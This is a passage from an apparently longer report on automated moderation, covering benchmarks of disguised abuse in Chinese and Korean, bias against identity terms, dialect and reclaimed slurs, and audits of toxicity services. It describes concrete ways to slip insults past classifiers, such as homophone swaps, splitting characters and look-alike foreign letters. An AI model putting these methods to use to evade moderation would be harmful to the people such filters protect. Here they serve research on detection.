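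None of those tasks was moderation. Someone disguising an insult also alters the word that matters most, whereas a Wikipedia editor's typing error can occur in any word. Some of the most detailed tests on disguised abuse use Chinese and Korean, whose writing systems allow alterations that the Latin alphabet doesn't.

### Chinese words that sound alike

Chinese has thousands of characters, and many sound the same or differ only in tone. A writer can replace a character with one that sounds similar, and a reader can work out the meaning by sounding out the sentence. Writers can also use digits, because the word for "four" sounds like the word for "die". The result need not contain any misspellings. For example, one sentence's characters mean "This building is sheltered from the wind", but read aloud they sound like "This idiot has gone crazy".

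In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a program to replace 30 percent of the characters in each of 4,582 sentences, about half of them offensive, with sound-alikes. A second version of the dataset used emoji instead. They measured performance with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for offensive and harmless text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.796 on the original sentences, 0.727 on the sound-alikes and 0.754 on the emoji version. The score for a simple list of offensive words fell from 0.300 on the original sentences to 0.003 on the sound-alikes.

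Those GPT-4o scores are for instructions written in Chinese. With English instructions, it scored 0.764 on the original sentences and 0.621 on the emoji version. The emoji therefore lowered its score by 4 points with Chinese instructions and 14 with English ones, so two sites could use the same model on the same posts and miss very different amounts of abuse.

Guo, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Pronunciation* that programs make simpler and more predictable replacements than people do. Their dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, contains 500 real comments from the Chinese platform RedNote, all with sound-based substitutions. Half are offensive, and the rest are mostly wordplay and typing errors. Unlike NoisyHate, it can therefore be used to test whether a model mistakes odd writing for abuse.

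| Model | Offensive comments missed, out of 250 | Harmless comments flagged, out of 250 | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 | 0.597 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 132 | 16 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 104 | 38 | 0.662 |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 | 0.672 |

All four models missed over 40 percent of the offensive comments but rarely flagged the harmless ones. The model with the lowest F1 might suit some sites best. In the previous section's example, a news site received 500 oddly spelled comments a day, of which 25 were toxic and 475 acceptable. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would catch 11 of the toxic comments and wrongly flag 11 acceptable ones. Qwen2.5-72B would catch 15 and wrongly flag 72.

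Guo and colleagues have no undisguised versions of these comments, so their results don't show how many misses the substitutions caused. Some of the comments might have been hard to classify even without them.

When the researchers asked five general models to reason step by step, all five missed more offensive comments, and GPT-4o's misses rose from 141 to 157. Given the sentence about the sheltered building, GPT-4o wrote that it had found no sound-alikes and judged the comment harmless. o3-mini and QwQ-32B, which are designed to reason before answering, had the two highest F1 scores, but they were only about a point ahead of Qwen2.5-72B.

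Adding a Pinyin version of the comment helped more. Pinyin is the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, so it gives the model the sounds directly. GPT-4o then missed 125 offensive comments and flagged nine harmless ones. Guo and colleagues say that Pinyin recovers much of the lost accuracy, but the model still missed half of the offensive comments.

Adding Pinyin to the text had mixed results in Xiao and colleagues' tests, although they concluded that it made detection worse. It raised GPT-4o's score on the sound-alikes from 0.727 to 0.741 but lowered its score on ordinary sentences from 0.796 to 0.763. The three smaller models did no better with it. Pinyin may therefore be worth adding only when the model is strong and the comment already looks disguised.

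### The same text with and without altered characters

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to the shapes of characters. Many Chinese characters consist of simpler parts, such as 加, "add", which combines 力, "strength", with 口, "mouth". A writer can split 加 into 力口, which the researchers call decomposition. A writer can also use the Japanese letters カロ, which look almost the same as 力口 but have different computer codes. This is cross-script substitution. Readers can still recognize the original character in both forms.

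The benchmark has 980 short texts from three existing collections, including PCR-ToxiCN. Each has one of four labels: hostile (an attack on a social group), abusive (any other attack), benign, or context-dependent (too unclear to judge). Hostile and abusive texts count as harmful. In each text, the researchers marked the few words that decide the label, such as an insult. They then altered only those words, only the background, or both.

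The study tested the texts on 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each comparison pairs a model's answer on an altered text with its answer on the original under the same conditions. Because every text appears in many conditions, there are 176,916 pairs.

| Part of the text altered | Fall in accuracy, in points | Correct decisions that survived |
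| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisive words | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Background | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |
| All conditions together | 5.0 | 75.7% |

Overall, the share of harmful texts that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts that they wrongly called harmful rose by 4.7 points. When the researchers altered both parts of the text, the share of harmful texts missed rose by 12.5 points.

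Accuracy fell by only 5 points, even though almost a quarter of the correct decisions became wrong, because the models also got some altered texts right after getting the originals wrong. Working back from the results for each label, I estimate that about 21,600 decisions went from right to wrong and 12,700 from wrong to right. Many of these decisions were probably about borderline texts, where any small edit can change the answer. Some of the new errors wouldn't matter to a website, because a change from "hostile" to "abusive" counts as an error even if the site would remove the comment under both labels.

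Altering the decisive words lowered accuracy more than altering the background did. The gap was 2.0 points, or 1.8 after adjusting for the number of altered characters. But false alarms rose almost as much when only the background was altered (4.8 points) as when only the decisive words were (5.1 points). Strange characters evidently make a model more likely to label a harmless comment as harmful, even when the words that show it to be harmless are intact.

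### How far to trust the labels

The models labeled only half of the unaltered texts correctly. They were right on 89 percent of the benign texts but only 30 percent of the abusive ones and 6 percent of the context-dependent ones.

The labels are part of the problem. Two people independently labelled all 980 texts, and their agreement was 0.333 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Wang and colleagues then reviewed the disagreements and settled on final labels, but many of these texts are open to more than one reading.

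Pairing each altered text with its original reduces the effect of labeling errors, because a change in a model's answer can be observed without knowing the correct label. But the label determines whether that change counts as a new miss or a corrected false alarm, so the rises of 6.1 and 4.7 points are less certain than they appear.

The evidence that people can read the altered characters is stronger. Two annotators each saw 572 altered forms without surrounding text and identified the original character 99.1 percent of the time. This isn't directly comparable with the models' 75.7 percent, because the annotators were naming single characters rather than judging whole comments. The researchers had also removed forms they considered unreadable.

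### Differences between models

Individual results differ greatly from the average. The next table covers a smaller set of 157 texts, balanced so that the decisive words and the background had equal numbers of characters that could be changed. The models received the comments as text, with both parts altered and no warning about disguises.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Correct decisions surviving decomposition | Correct decisions surviving cross-script substitution |
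| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.2% | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 69.4% | 88.2% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.7% | 85.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.0% | 83.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 65.0% | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.6% | 63.3% | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost only about two of its roughly 105 correct decisions when the characters were split into parts. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the original texts but lost a third of its correct decisions when letters were replaced with look-alikes. A site therefore can't use a model's results on ordinary comments to predict how well the model will handle disguised ones. The benchmark's average is also a poor guide to any particular model, especially one released since.

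### Reading, recovering and judging

Each model had to copy out the text exactly as it appeared, write the message it thought the author intended, explain its meaning briefly and choose a label. This let Wang and colleagues identify the first step at which each response went wrong:

| First error | Share of responses to altered text |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the characters | 24.8% |
| Recovering the message | 12.0% |
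| Judging the message | 32.8% |
| No error | 30.4% |

The exact shares depend on how closely a copied or recovered text had to match the correct one. As the rule became stricter, reading errors rose from 17 to 34 percent and judging errors fell from 39 to 27 percent.

Judging errors are the largest group in the table, but the altered characters can't have caused all of them, since the models also mislabelled half of the original texts. Reading errors don't necessarily show that a model failed to understand the text. A model that understood a split character but copied it in its normal form would have made a reading error, because the instructions said to copy it unchanged.

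The models chose the correct label for about 45 percent of the altered texts, but only 30 percent of responses were right at every step. So about a third of the correct labels came from responses that had apparently misread the text or failed to recover the message. In an example from *ToxiCloakCN*, GPT-4o correctly called a disguised sentence offensive but misread part of it as a reference to domestic violence, an error that a test recording only labels would miss.

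### Warnings and pictures

Telling the models that the text might be deliberately disguised helped a little. On the balanced set, the average share of correct decisions that stayed correct when the text was disguised rose from 83.6 to 84.6 percent for decomposition and from 76.2 to 77.6 percent for cross-script substitution.

Some models gained much more from the warning. With both parts of the text altered, it raised GPT-5.5's share from 66.7 to 76.8 percent for cross-script substitution. Two models from the Intern family averaged 67 percent for decomposition without the warning and 78 percent with it. Adding worked examples of altered characters to their instructions gave only 72 percent, so more detailed instructions aren't always better. A warning takes almost no effort to add, but a site would have to test it on its own model and check that the model doesn't start flagging more harmless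 comments.

The researchers also showed ten of the models a picture of each comment instead of its text. Cross-script substitution then did less damage than decomposition, the reverse of the result with text, probably because カ looks like 力 in a picture but the two have unrelated codes in text. Decomposition was harder for the models to handle in pictures than in text, and 78.1 percent of their correct decisions stayed correct. Converting every comment to a picture would therefore make the models better at handling cross-script substitution but worse at handling decomposition.

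### Korean

The Korean alphabet, Hangeul, groups letters into square blocks, one for each syllable. A block has a consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. Many consonants sound similar to others, so a writer can change one letter in a block without making the word hard to recognise. Some blocks also look alike, which is how 멍멍이, "doggy", becomes 댕댕이. Korean readers can also understand text with odd spacing and shuffled syllables, and most know the Latin alphabet and some Chinese characters.

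Lee and colleagues based the rules for their KOTOX dataset on altered writing from sites such as Agoda, Booking.com and Google Maps. One of their sample phrases means "only Koreans can make out", which suggests that some reviewers wanted to get past translation software or foreign readers rather than a toxicity filter. The rules reflect real Korean writing, but they don't show how often people disguise insults in these ways. The dataset also combines two to four kinds of alteration in each sentence, so it is a much harder test than adding one letter to "stupid".

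Putting five examples in the prompt raised GPT-4.1's score for restoring these sentences from 42 to 53 out of 100, still far below the native speakers in the previous section.

The researchers also asked four language models to turn disguised toxic sentences into polite ones, and used Perspective to score the results. When given five examples, all four models produced sentences closer to the correct answers, but the toxicity scores went up. The researchers read the output and found that the models had often restored the normal spelling and kept the insult. The scores without examples may have been lower partly because Perspective missed insults that were still disguised.

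Small classifiers trained on KOTOX judged whether disguised sentences were toxic nearly as well as GPT-4.1 prompted with five examples, and sometimes better. The comparison favours the classifiers, which had trained on the same kinds of alteration. But the result fits OpenAI's experience that a dedicated classifier can outperform a model given a written policy, and a small classifier costs far less to run on every comment. A site that can collect and label enough disguised comments in its own language may do better to train a classifier and use the language model for comments the classifier can't label confidently.

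## Fairness tests on identity terms, dialect and reclaimed words

A classifier trained on a site's own comments also learns which groups people insult there. If most comments containing an identity term (a word that names a social group, such as "gay") are abusive, the classifier may start to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. Similar errors affect people who write in a dialect or who use a slur for their own group affectionately. Trying to catch disguised insults could make these errors more common, because a friendly respelling can look like a disguised insult.

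### How a group's name becomes a sign of abuse

Jigsaw's early toxicity models gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the Wikipedia talk-page comments used to train the models. "Gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments.

In a test sample from the same source, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. At that rate, 960 of every 10,000 comments would be toxic, and about 29 of those would contain "gay". Only 50 of the 10,000 would contain the word, so about 58 percent of the comments with "gay" in them would be toxic. The table repeats the calculation for other words.

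| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the word that were toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

(The published percentages are rounded, so the last column is approximate, especially for the rarer words.)

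A model trained on these comments can reduce its average loss by treating "gay" as evidence of toxicity. The comments included too few harmless uses of the word for the model to learn to use the rest of the sentence to tell "I am a gay man" from an insult. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which made the model more likely to misclassify a short harmless sentence containing "gay".

Outsiders noticed the same pattern. ConceptNet's 2017 blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* reported that Perspective's demonstration page scored "Islam is a major world religion" at 66 percent and the same sentence about Christianity at 37 percent. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) note that toxicity classifiers called "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. They propose measuring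 how much a prediction changes when one group's name replaces another. This works well for simple statements but less well for insults that rely on a stereotype, which may stop being insults when the group changes.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish a biased model from an unfair use of it. If a model gives comments containing "gay" toxicity scores that are too high, a site that deletes every comment above a threshold makes it harder to discuss gay people there. If the site instead reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, those comments may appear sooner than others, which is unfair to other commenters. If the site publishes reviewed comments in batches, the same bias may make no difference to commenters.

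### Template sentences and a remedy

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues inserted about 50 identity terms into template sentences such as "I am ___", which is harmless whichever group is named, and "I hate all ___", which is toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same templates, so a large difference in scores between two terms must come from the terms themselves.

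As a remedy, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the most affected terms, which increased the training data by less than 4 percent. They added enough passages for each term to bring its share of toxic examples down to the average for all comments, separately for short and long texts. They assumed that encyclopedia text was harmless, and when they checked 1,000 passages, they found that 99.5 percent were.

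Adding training data of any kind could have helped, so the researchers also trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages added. They trained each model ten times.

| Training data | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on templates | Sum of differences in false-positive rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 |
| With random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 |
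| With harmless uses of identity terms | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 |

The last column compares the false-positive rate for each term, FPR(t), with the rate for all the templates together, FPR:

sum over all terms of |FPR − FPR(t)|.

With about 50 terms, this sum can't exceed about 50, so the published figures are probably totals across all ten training runs. If so, the rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points with the original comments and 10 points after the remedy. Random passages didn't help, which is good evidence that the harmless uses of identity terms caused the improvement.

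The remedy barely reduced performance on ordinary comments. Miss rates also became slightly more even across terms, so there was no sign that the model had begun to miss more attacks on particular groups. But "I am gay" is much easier to classify than most real comments about gay people, and someone had to decide in advance which terms needed extra examples.

### Three AUCs for each group

The template AUC rose by less than a hundredth, although the false-positive rates changed a good deal. An overall AUC can hide a serious problem with one group. Borkan and colleagues, also at Jigsaw, therefore proposed calculating three AUCs for each group:

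- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both name the group. A low value means the model can't separate the two when people discuss that group.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares harmless comments that name the group with toxic comments that don't. A low value points to false positives.
- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that name the group with harmless comments that don't. A low value points to false negatives.

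Suppose a site scores these 26 comments, four of which name a certain group:

| Comments | Number | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, group not named | 18 | all 0.1 |
| Toxic, group not named | 4 | all 0.6 |
| Harmless, group named | 2 | 0.4 and 0.7 |
| Toxic, group named | 2 | both 0.9 |

The 6 toxic comments and 20 harmless ones make 120 pairs. The toxic comment scores higher in all but four of them, where it scores 0.6 and the harmless one scores 0.7. The overall AUC is therefore 116/120, or 0.97. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1. But BPSN AUC uses only eight pairs, including all four mistakes, so it is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

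With a threshold of 0.5, the site would catch all six toxic comments. It would also flag one of the two harmless comments about the group, but none of the other 18 harmless comments. With a threshold of 0.8, it would no longer flag the harmless comment but would miss four of the six toxic ones.

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with a later one that Jigsaw had trained with the added harmless text. On the English templates, the BPSN values were:

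| Term | First model | Later model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

More than half the time, the first model scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence about some other group. Its subgroup AUC for the word was 0.98, so it could separate hostile uses from harmless ones, but it scored both too high.

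Even the later model still scored harmless sentences with some terms higher than other harmless sentences. Borkan and colleagues measured this with the average equality gap, which for harmless text is

1/2 − P(a harmless sentence without the term scores higher than one with it).

A value of 0 means no difference. The later model's value for "homosexual" was 0.45, so a harmless sentence with the word outscored a harmless sentence without it about 95 percent of the time. For "bisexual" this happened about 91 percent of the time, even though its BPSN AUC was 0.99. The three AUCs fall only when harmless text outscores toxic text, so they can stay high even when a smaller rise in scores pushes some harmless comments over a site's threshold.

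The improvement was also smaller on real comments. The researchers had crowd workers label 450,000 comments by the groups they referred to, which caught phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of terms would miss. On comments shorter than 100 characters, the later model did better for most groups, but not for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. Across comments of all lengths, the two models performed about the same. The added examples seem to have helped mainly with the groups and comment lengths they covered.

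### The multilingual test in 2022

Lees and colleagues applied the same three measures to Perspective's byte-level model in 12 languages, using about two million sentences generated from templates written by native speakers. Most values were above 0.7. Across combinations of group and language, the model scored higher than a small version of Google's mT5 more often than it scored lower.

However, BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower for 동성애자 in Korean and 同性愛者 in Japanese, both of which mean "homosexual". A harmless sentence containing one of these words was at least as likely as not to get a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it. The first English model had the same fault with "homosexual". On ordinary comments, the byte-level model's AUC was 0.938 in Korean and 0.867 in Japanese, so a publisher who saw only those figures would not have known about the problem with these words.

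The researchers appear to have run this test on the smaller version of the model, but Jigsaw launched the larger one for Korean and Japanese in December 2021. Lees and colleagues write that the larger version was the first to meet Jigsaw's standards for those languages, and that some earlier candidates had failed because of bias. Either the larger version did better on these two words or the standards allowed values this low. The researchers called for more work to remove the bias.

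The English results were better. After extra training on Civil Comments, the smaller model was 94.2 percent accurate overall and 82.6 percent accurate on the worst of eight groups. The previous best for the worst group was 70 percent.

### African-American English

A comment can also score too high without naming any group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied African-American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not exclusive to them. Some of its everyday idioms use words that are rude in other kinds of English. Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 percent. An equivalent in the dialect, which replaces "him" with "his" and a mild swear word, scored 95 percent.

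The researchers used two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labelled, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. A program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, based on patterns in 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data. Tweets likely to be in African-American English were more often labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

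Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it applied these labels to tweets that didn't have them:

| Classifier's error | African-American English | White-aligned English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly labelled "offensive" (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly labelled "abusive" (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African-American English (94.3 percent) than on white-aligned English (87.5 percent). Raters had probably labeled most of the African-American English tweets offensive, so a classifier that overused that label was usually right. Anyone who compared only the accuracy figures would have concluded that it served Black users better.

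That imbalance also makes the false-positive rates harder to interpret. When most of a group's tweets are offensive, even a classifier that ignores dialect may wrongly flag a larger share of the group's inoffensive tweets, because they tend to resemble the offensive ones. The smaller collection came from a search for terms listed in a hate speech database, so its tweets weren't typical of either dialect.

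The gap persisted in more ordinary tweets, but its size depended on how the researchers identified the groups. In a collection of 56 million tweets sorted by estimated dialect, the first classifier gave tweets in African-American English an average 39 percent probability of being offensive, compared with 19 percent for white-aligned English. For tweets from people who had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 20 percent for Black authors and 13.5 percent for white authors. The survey comparison doesn't depend on estimating dialect, and it is more relevant to claims about how software treats Black users, since many of them tweet in standard English much of the time.

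Perspective's results were mixed. In December 2018, its toxicity scores had correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 with African-American English in the two labelled collections. In random samples of the other two collections, the correlations were only 0.06 with the dialect and 0.04 with Black authorship. Black authors made up about a tenth of the survey group, which keeps the correlation low. If they tweeted as often as everyone else, a correlation of 0.04 means that their average score was about a seventh of a standard deviation higher. That is a small difference for a typical tweet, but it doesn't rule out scores as high as 95 for some people's ordinary language.

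Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that testing this would take a deep understanding of how different communities swear. The paired sentences don't depend on that assumption, because both versions mean the same thing. The overall pattern isn't peculiar to their collections either. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found systematic racial bias with all five. (Davidson and Weber had helped to create the smaller of the collections that Sap and colleagues used.)

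### Drag queens and white nationalists

Some LGBTQ people trade insults as a form of affection. Linguists call this mock impoliteness, and one argument for it is that it prepares people for real hostility. In *Building a thick skin for each other*, McKinnon (2017) analysed one such practice, "reading", in the backstage conversation of four drag queens.

In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens and compared the scores with those of other accounts, including white nationalists'. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity scores than white nationalists' accounts. When the researchers read the tweets, they found words that are usually offensive but had a different meaning in LGBTQ speech, a difference Perspective hadn't detected.

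The comparison between drag queens and white nationalists doesn't show how many of the drag queens' tweets Perspective got wrong. Part of the contrast exists because Perspective measures rudeness, and white nationalists can write politely. A drag queen's tweet can also be sincerely rude, since famous performers have opponents and may be addressing one of them rather than a friend.

Reading individual tweets gives stronger evidence, but the correct label still depends on the audience. McKinnon studied performers who knew one another, whereas a stranger on Twitter may see the same joke without knowing the relationship and feel insulted. The correct labels are much less uncertain for HateCheck's sentences with reclaimed slurs, because annotators had agreed that they weren't hateful. Perspective judged only 28 percent of those sentences correctly.

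Some of these errors may affect the language models that could replace Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues point out that AI developers who filtered training text with Perspective removed a disproportionate amount of African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs. They argue that the resulting models understand these communities less well. A language model used for moderation could then misjudge the same people because its training text included too little of their ordinary conversation.

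### What raters know and believe

A model trained on crowd workers' labels can judge dialect only as well as the workers do. Sap and colleagues tested whether extra information about a tweet would change how workers rated it, collecting five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the text, a second also saw the estimated dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for tweets in African-American English.

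| Information shown | Offensive to the worker | Could offend anyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Estimated dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the fall from 26.9 to 23.2 percent. The second column matters for a model trained on the share of raters who say "yes", because its average target for the same tweets would be about 0.43 with one set of instructions and 0.30 with another.

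The experiment can't show that the lower ratings are more accurate. Workers in the second and third groups read in their instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so some may simply have followed the hint. The researchers also suggest that workers might have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and the study doesn't compare their answers with those of people who speak the dialect.

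Raters' beliefs and demographic backgrounds also affect what they label toxic in borderline cases, according to a 2022 study by Sap and other researchers that Hartmann and colleagues cite. Jigsaw didn't publish this information about Perspective's raters, so outsiders can measure the gap between dialects but can't tell whether it came from the choice of raters, their instructions or the comments they saw. Each cause would need a different solution. Hiring more raters, for example, wouldn't help much if they all came from the same background.

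Giving the software the same information as the raters in the third group would be difficult. A site would have to ask users their race or guess it from their writing, and an abusive user could imitate the dialect. Hartmann and colleagues want a successor to Perspective to consider who is speaking and to whom, but they admit this means storing more personal data about the people who could suffer most from its misuse.

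### When a friendly spelling looks like a disguise

Efforts to catch disguised insults could increase these false positives, and the 2017 test on ConceptNet gave an early sign of how. "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4 percent for toxicity, and "Hello, my name is Shaniqua" scored 21 percent. Perspective's team later told the blogger that the model had no inherent bias against non-white names. They said names such as "DeShawn" scored higher because of how the model handled words outside its vocabulary, and that the vocabulary happened to include all the names typical of white Americans.

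That explanation doesn't make the scores any fairer to Shaniqua, but it does show how a reasonable defence against evasion could cause bias. An unfamiliar word in an angry comment may well be a disguised insult, so a developer might make the model score all unfamiliar words as more toxic. The model would then catch more spellings like "idiiot", but it would also give higher scores to names that were rare in its training data.

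Dialect spellings carry a similar risk. One example that Sap and colleagues showed their raters is a complaint about "dem stupid traffic lights", where "dem" is an ordinary spelling of how some people say "them". A model trained to associate altered spellings with abuse could classify "dem" and "stupid" together as a disguised attack.

Reclaimed slurs are even harder to handle because the friendly form may be a respelling of the hostile one. In the larger of Sap and colleagues' two collections, the words that most strongly predicted the label "hateful" were the singular and plural of a slur, spelled with the changed ending that many Black Americans use among friends. A spelling corrector that matches words within a few edits of a listed slur could replace this friendly form with the hostile one, turning a greeting into racist abuse.

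The harm would fall mainly on those who use such spellings most. Suppose that a service flags 5 percent of all harmless comments, and that a new defence raises this to 20 percent for harmless comments with unusual spelling. For any group of users, the increase is

h × 15 percentage points,

where h is the share of the group's harmless comments that have unusual spelling. If h is 2 percent for nine-tenths of a site's harmless comments and 30 percent for the rest, which come from one community, the false-positive rate rises from 5 to 5.3 percent for most users and to 9.5 percent for that community. (These figures are invented.) The site's overall rate would rise only to about 5.7 percent, so its moderators might not notice anything wrong.

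A conflict between catching disguises and treating harmless writers fairly is plausible, but the studies described so far haven't measured it. Doing so would require scoring the same harmless dialect, reclaimed words and playful spellings before and after a developer strengthened the model against disguises, with the threshold unchanged. HateCheck includes both misspelled hate and reclaimed slurs, but each model was tested only once. Lees and colleagues came closer. They tested the byte-level model on altered spellings and on identity terms, and gave it extra training on altered comments, but they didn't report repeating the identity-term test afterwards.

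In the earlier results for Chinese comments, the language models that missed fewer disguised insults also flagged more harmless comments. This is only a hint, because the models differ in many other ways and lowering a threshold would produce the same pattern. The Korean experiment is more encouraging, because a classifier trained on altered sentences, both neutral and toxic, learned to tell them apart fairly well.

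A developer who adds disguised insults to the training data could extend Dixon and colleagues' remedy by also adding harmless comments with dialect spellings, stretched words and reclaimed slurs. Jigsaw got thousands of harmless uses of "gay" from encyclopedia articles with almost no labelling, but such articles contain very little friendly banter. The new examples would have to come from real conversations, and raters who don't know the dialect could mark many of them as toxic. Training on those labels would teach the model the same error the examples were supposed to correct.

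## Outside audits of services in use

A publisher can test a commercial toxicity service by sending it text and studying the scores, but it can't search the service's training data for mislabelled banter or missing dialects. A test that uses only inputs and outputs is called a black-box audit, and outsiders can rarely do any other kind.

In the simplest audit, the auditor sends the service texts that people have already labelled and counts the disagreements between the labels and the service's output. To investigate a disagreement, the auditor can swap or hide one word at a time and see how far the score moves. Sending the same texts again a year later will show whether the service has changed. None of these tests reveals why a service has a bias. The results also depend on the quality of the labels, since the audit counts every disagreement as the service's error.

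### Five services in 2024

In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues compared Perspective with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and the moderation feature of Google's Natural Language API. They sent the services more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They ran the main tests twice, some months apart, and got consistent results.

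The texts came from four public datasets. Civil Comments has long comments from news sites, and HateXplain has short, mostly explicit posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written statements that imply hatred of a group without using slurs. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, and appear to have counted any score above 0.5 as a flag. Perspective's results were:

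| Dataset | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil Comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 0.972 |
| HateXplain | 42.3% | 20.6% | 0.702 |
| SBIC | 21.8% | 55.0% | 0.739 |
| ToxiGen | 1.2% | 75.4% | 0.829 |

Perspective missed three-quarters of the implied hate in ToxiGen, more than any of its rivals. Amazon missed 52 percent and Microsoft 64 percent. Google missed 36 percent, but it also flagged 39 percent of the harmless texts. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

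The paper reports a 33.2 percent miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen, which is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. When half of a dataset is hateful, accuracy is 1 minus the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, so OpenAI's accuracy of 70.3 percent and false-positive rate of 5.6 percent imply that it missed about 54 percent of the hateful text, slightly more than Amazon.

All five services flagged over 40 percent of the posts labeled harmless in HateXplain, so the dataset is probably part of the problem. When the researchers read a sample of Perspective's false positives from HateXplain and ToxiGen, they judged 13 percent to be hateful after all.

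### Misses that a lower threshold would catch

Perspective ranked ToxiGen's statements better than Amazon did (an AUC of 0.829 against 0.792) but classified fewer of them correctly (62 percent against 70 percent). Perspective evidently gave many hateful statements higher scores than the harmless ones, but still below 0.5. A website can fix this by lowering the threshold, without a new model.

The possible gain can be estimated roughly by assuming that the hateful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.829 would then put the centres of the curves about 1.34 standard deviations apart. A threshold halfway between them would miss about 25 percent of the hateful statements and flag about 25 percent of the harmless ones. With that threshold, the site would catch three times as much implied hate but flag about twenty times as many harmless statements. A site where such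 hate is rare might reasonably reject that trade-off.

Jigsaw's guidance suggested a threshold of 0.7, which can only have increased the misses. Hartmann and colleagues still credit Jigsaw with giving more advice on thresholds than the other four providers. They want all providers to explain which kinds of text their services handle badly.

### Why Civil Comments may favour Jigsaw

Perspective's AUC of 0.972 on Civil Comments falls within the 0.97 to 0.99 range Jigsaw reported from its own tests, but its results on the other three datasets are far lower. As in the NoisyHate test, Perspective may have been trained on some of the comments it scored. Even if it wasn't, the labels came from Jigsaw and reflect the same idea of toxicity that Perspective learned to predict.

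The test was also easy in other ways. The researchers kept only comments on which all the raters agreed, and the long comments gave every service more evidence. Amazon did slightly better than Perspective here, with an AUC of 0.974, so the high score can't be entirely a home advantage. (Amazon doesn't disclose its training data, which could include the same public comments.)

### Swapping and hiding words

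In their second experiment, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the group named in each sentence, replacing a marginalised group with a dominant one. They used 25,738 sentences made from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. Most marginalised groups' names raised the scores relative to the dominant groups' names. "Gay" raised them by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the broader "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latino people often scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

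The differences were larger for harmless sentences than for hateful ones. A sentence that already scores 0.95 can't score much higher, so a test using only hateful sentences would have made the services look fairer than they are.

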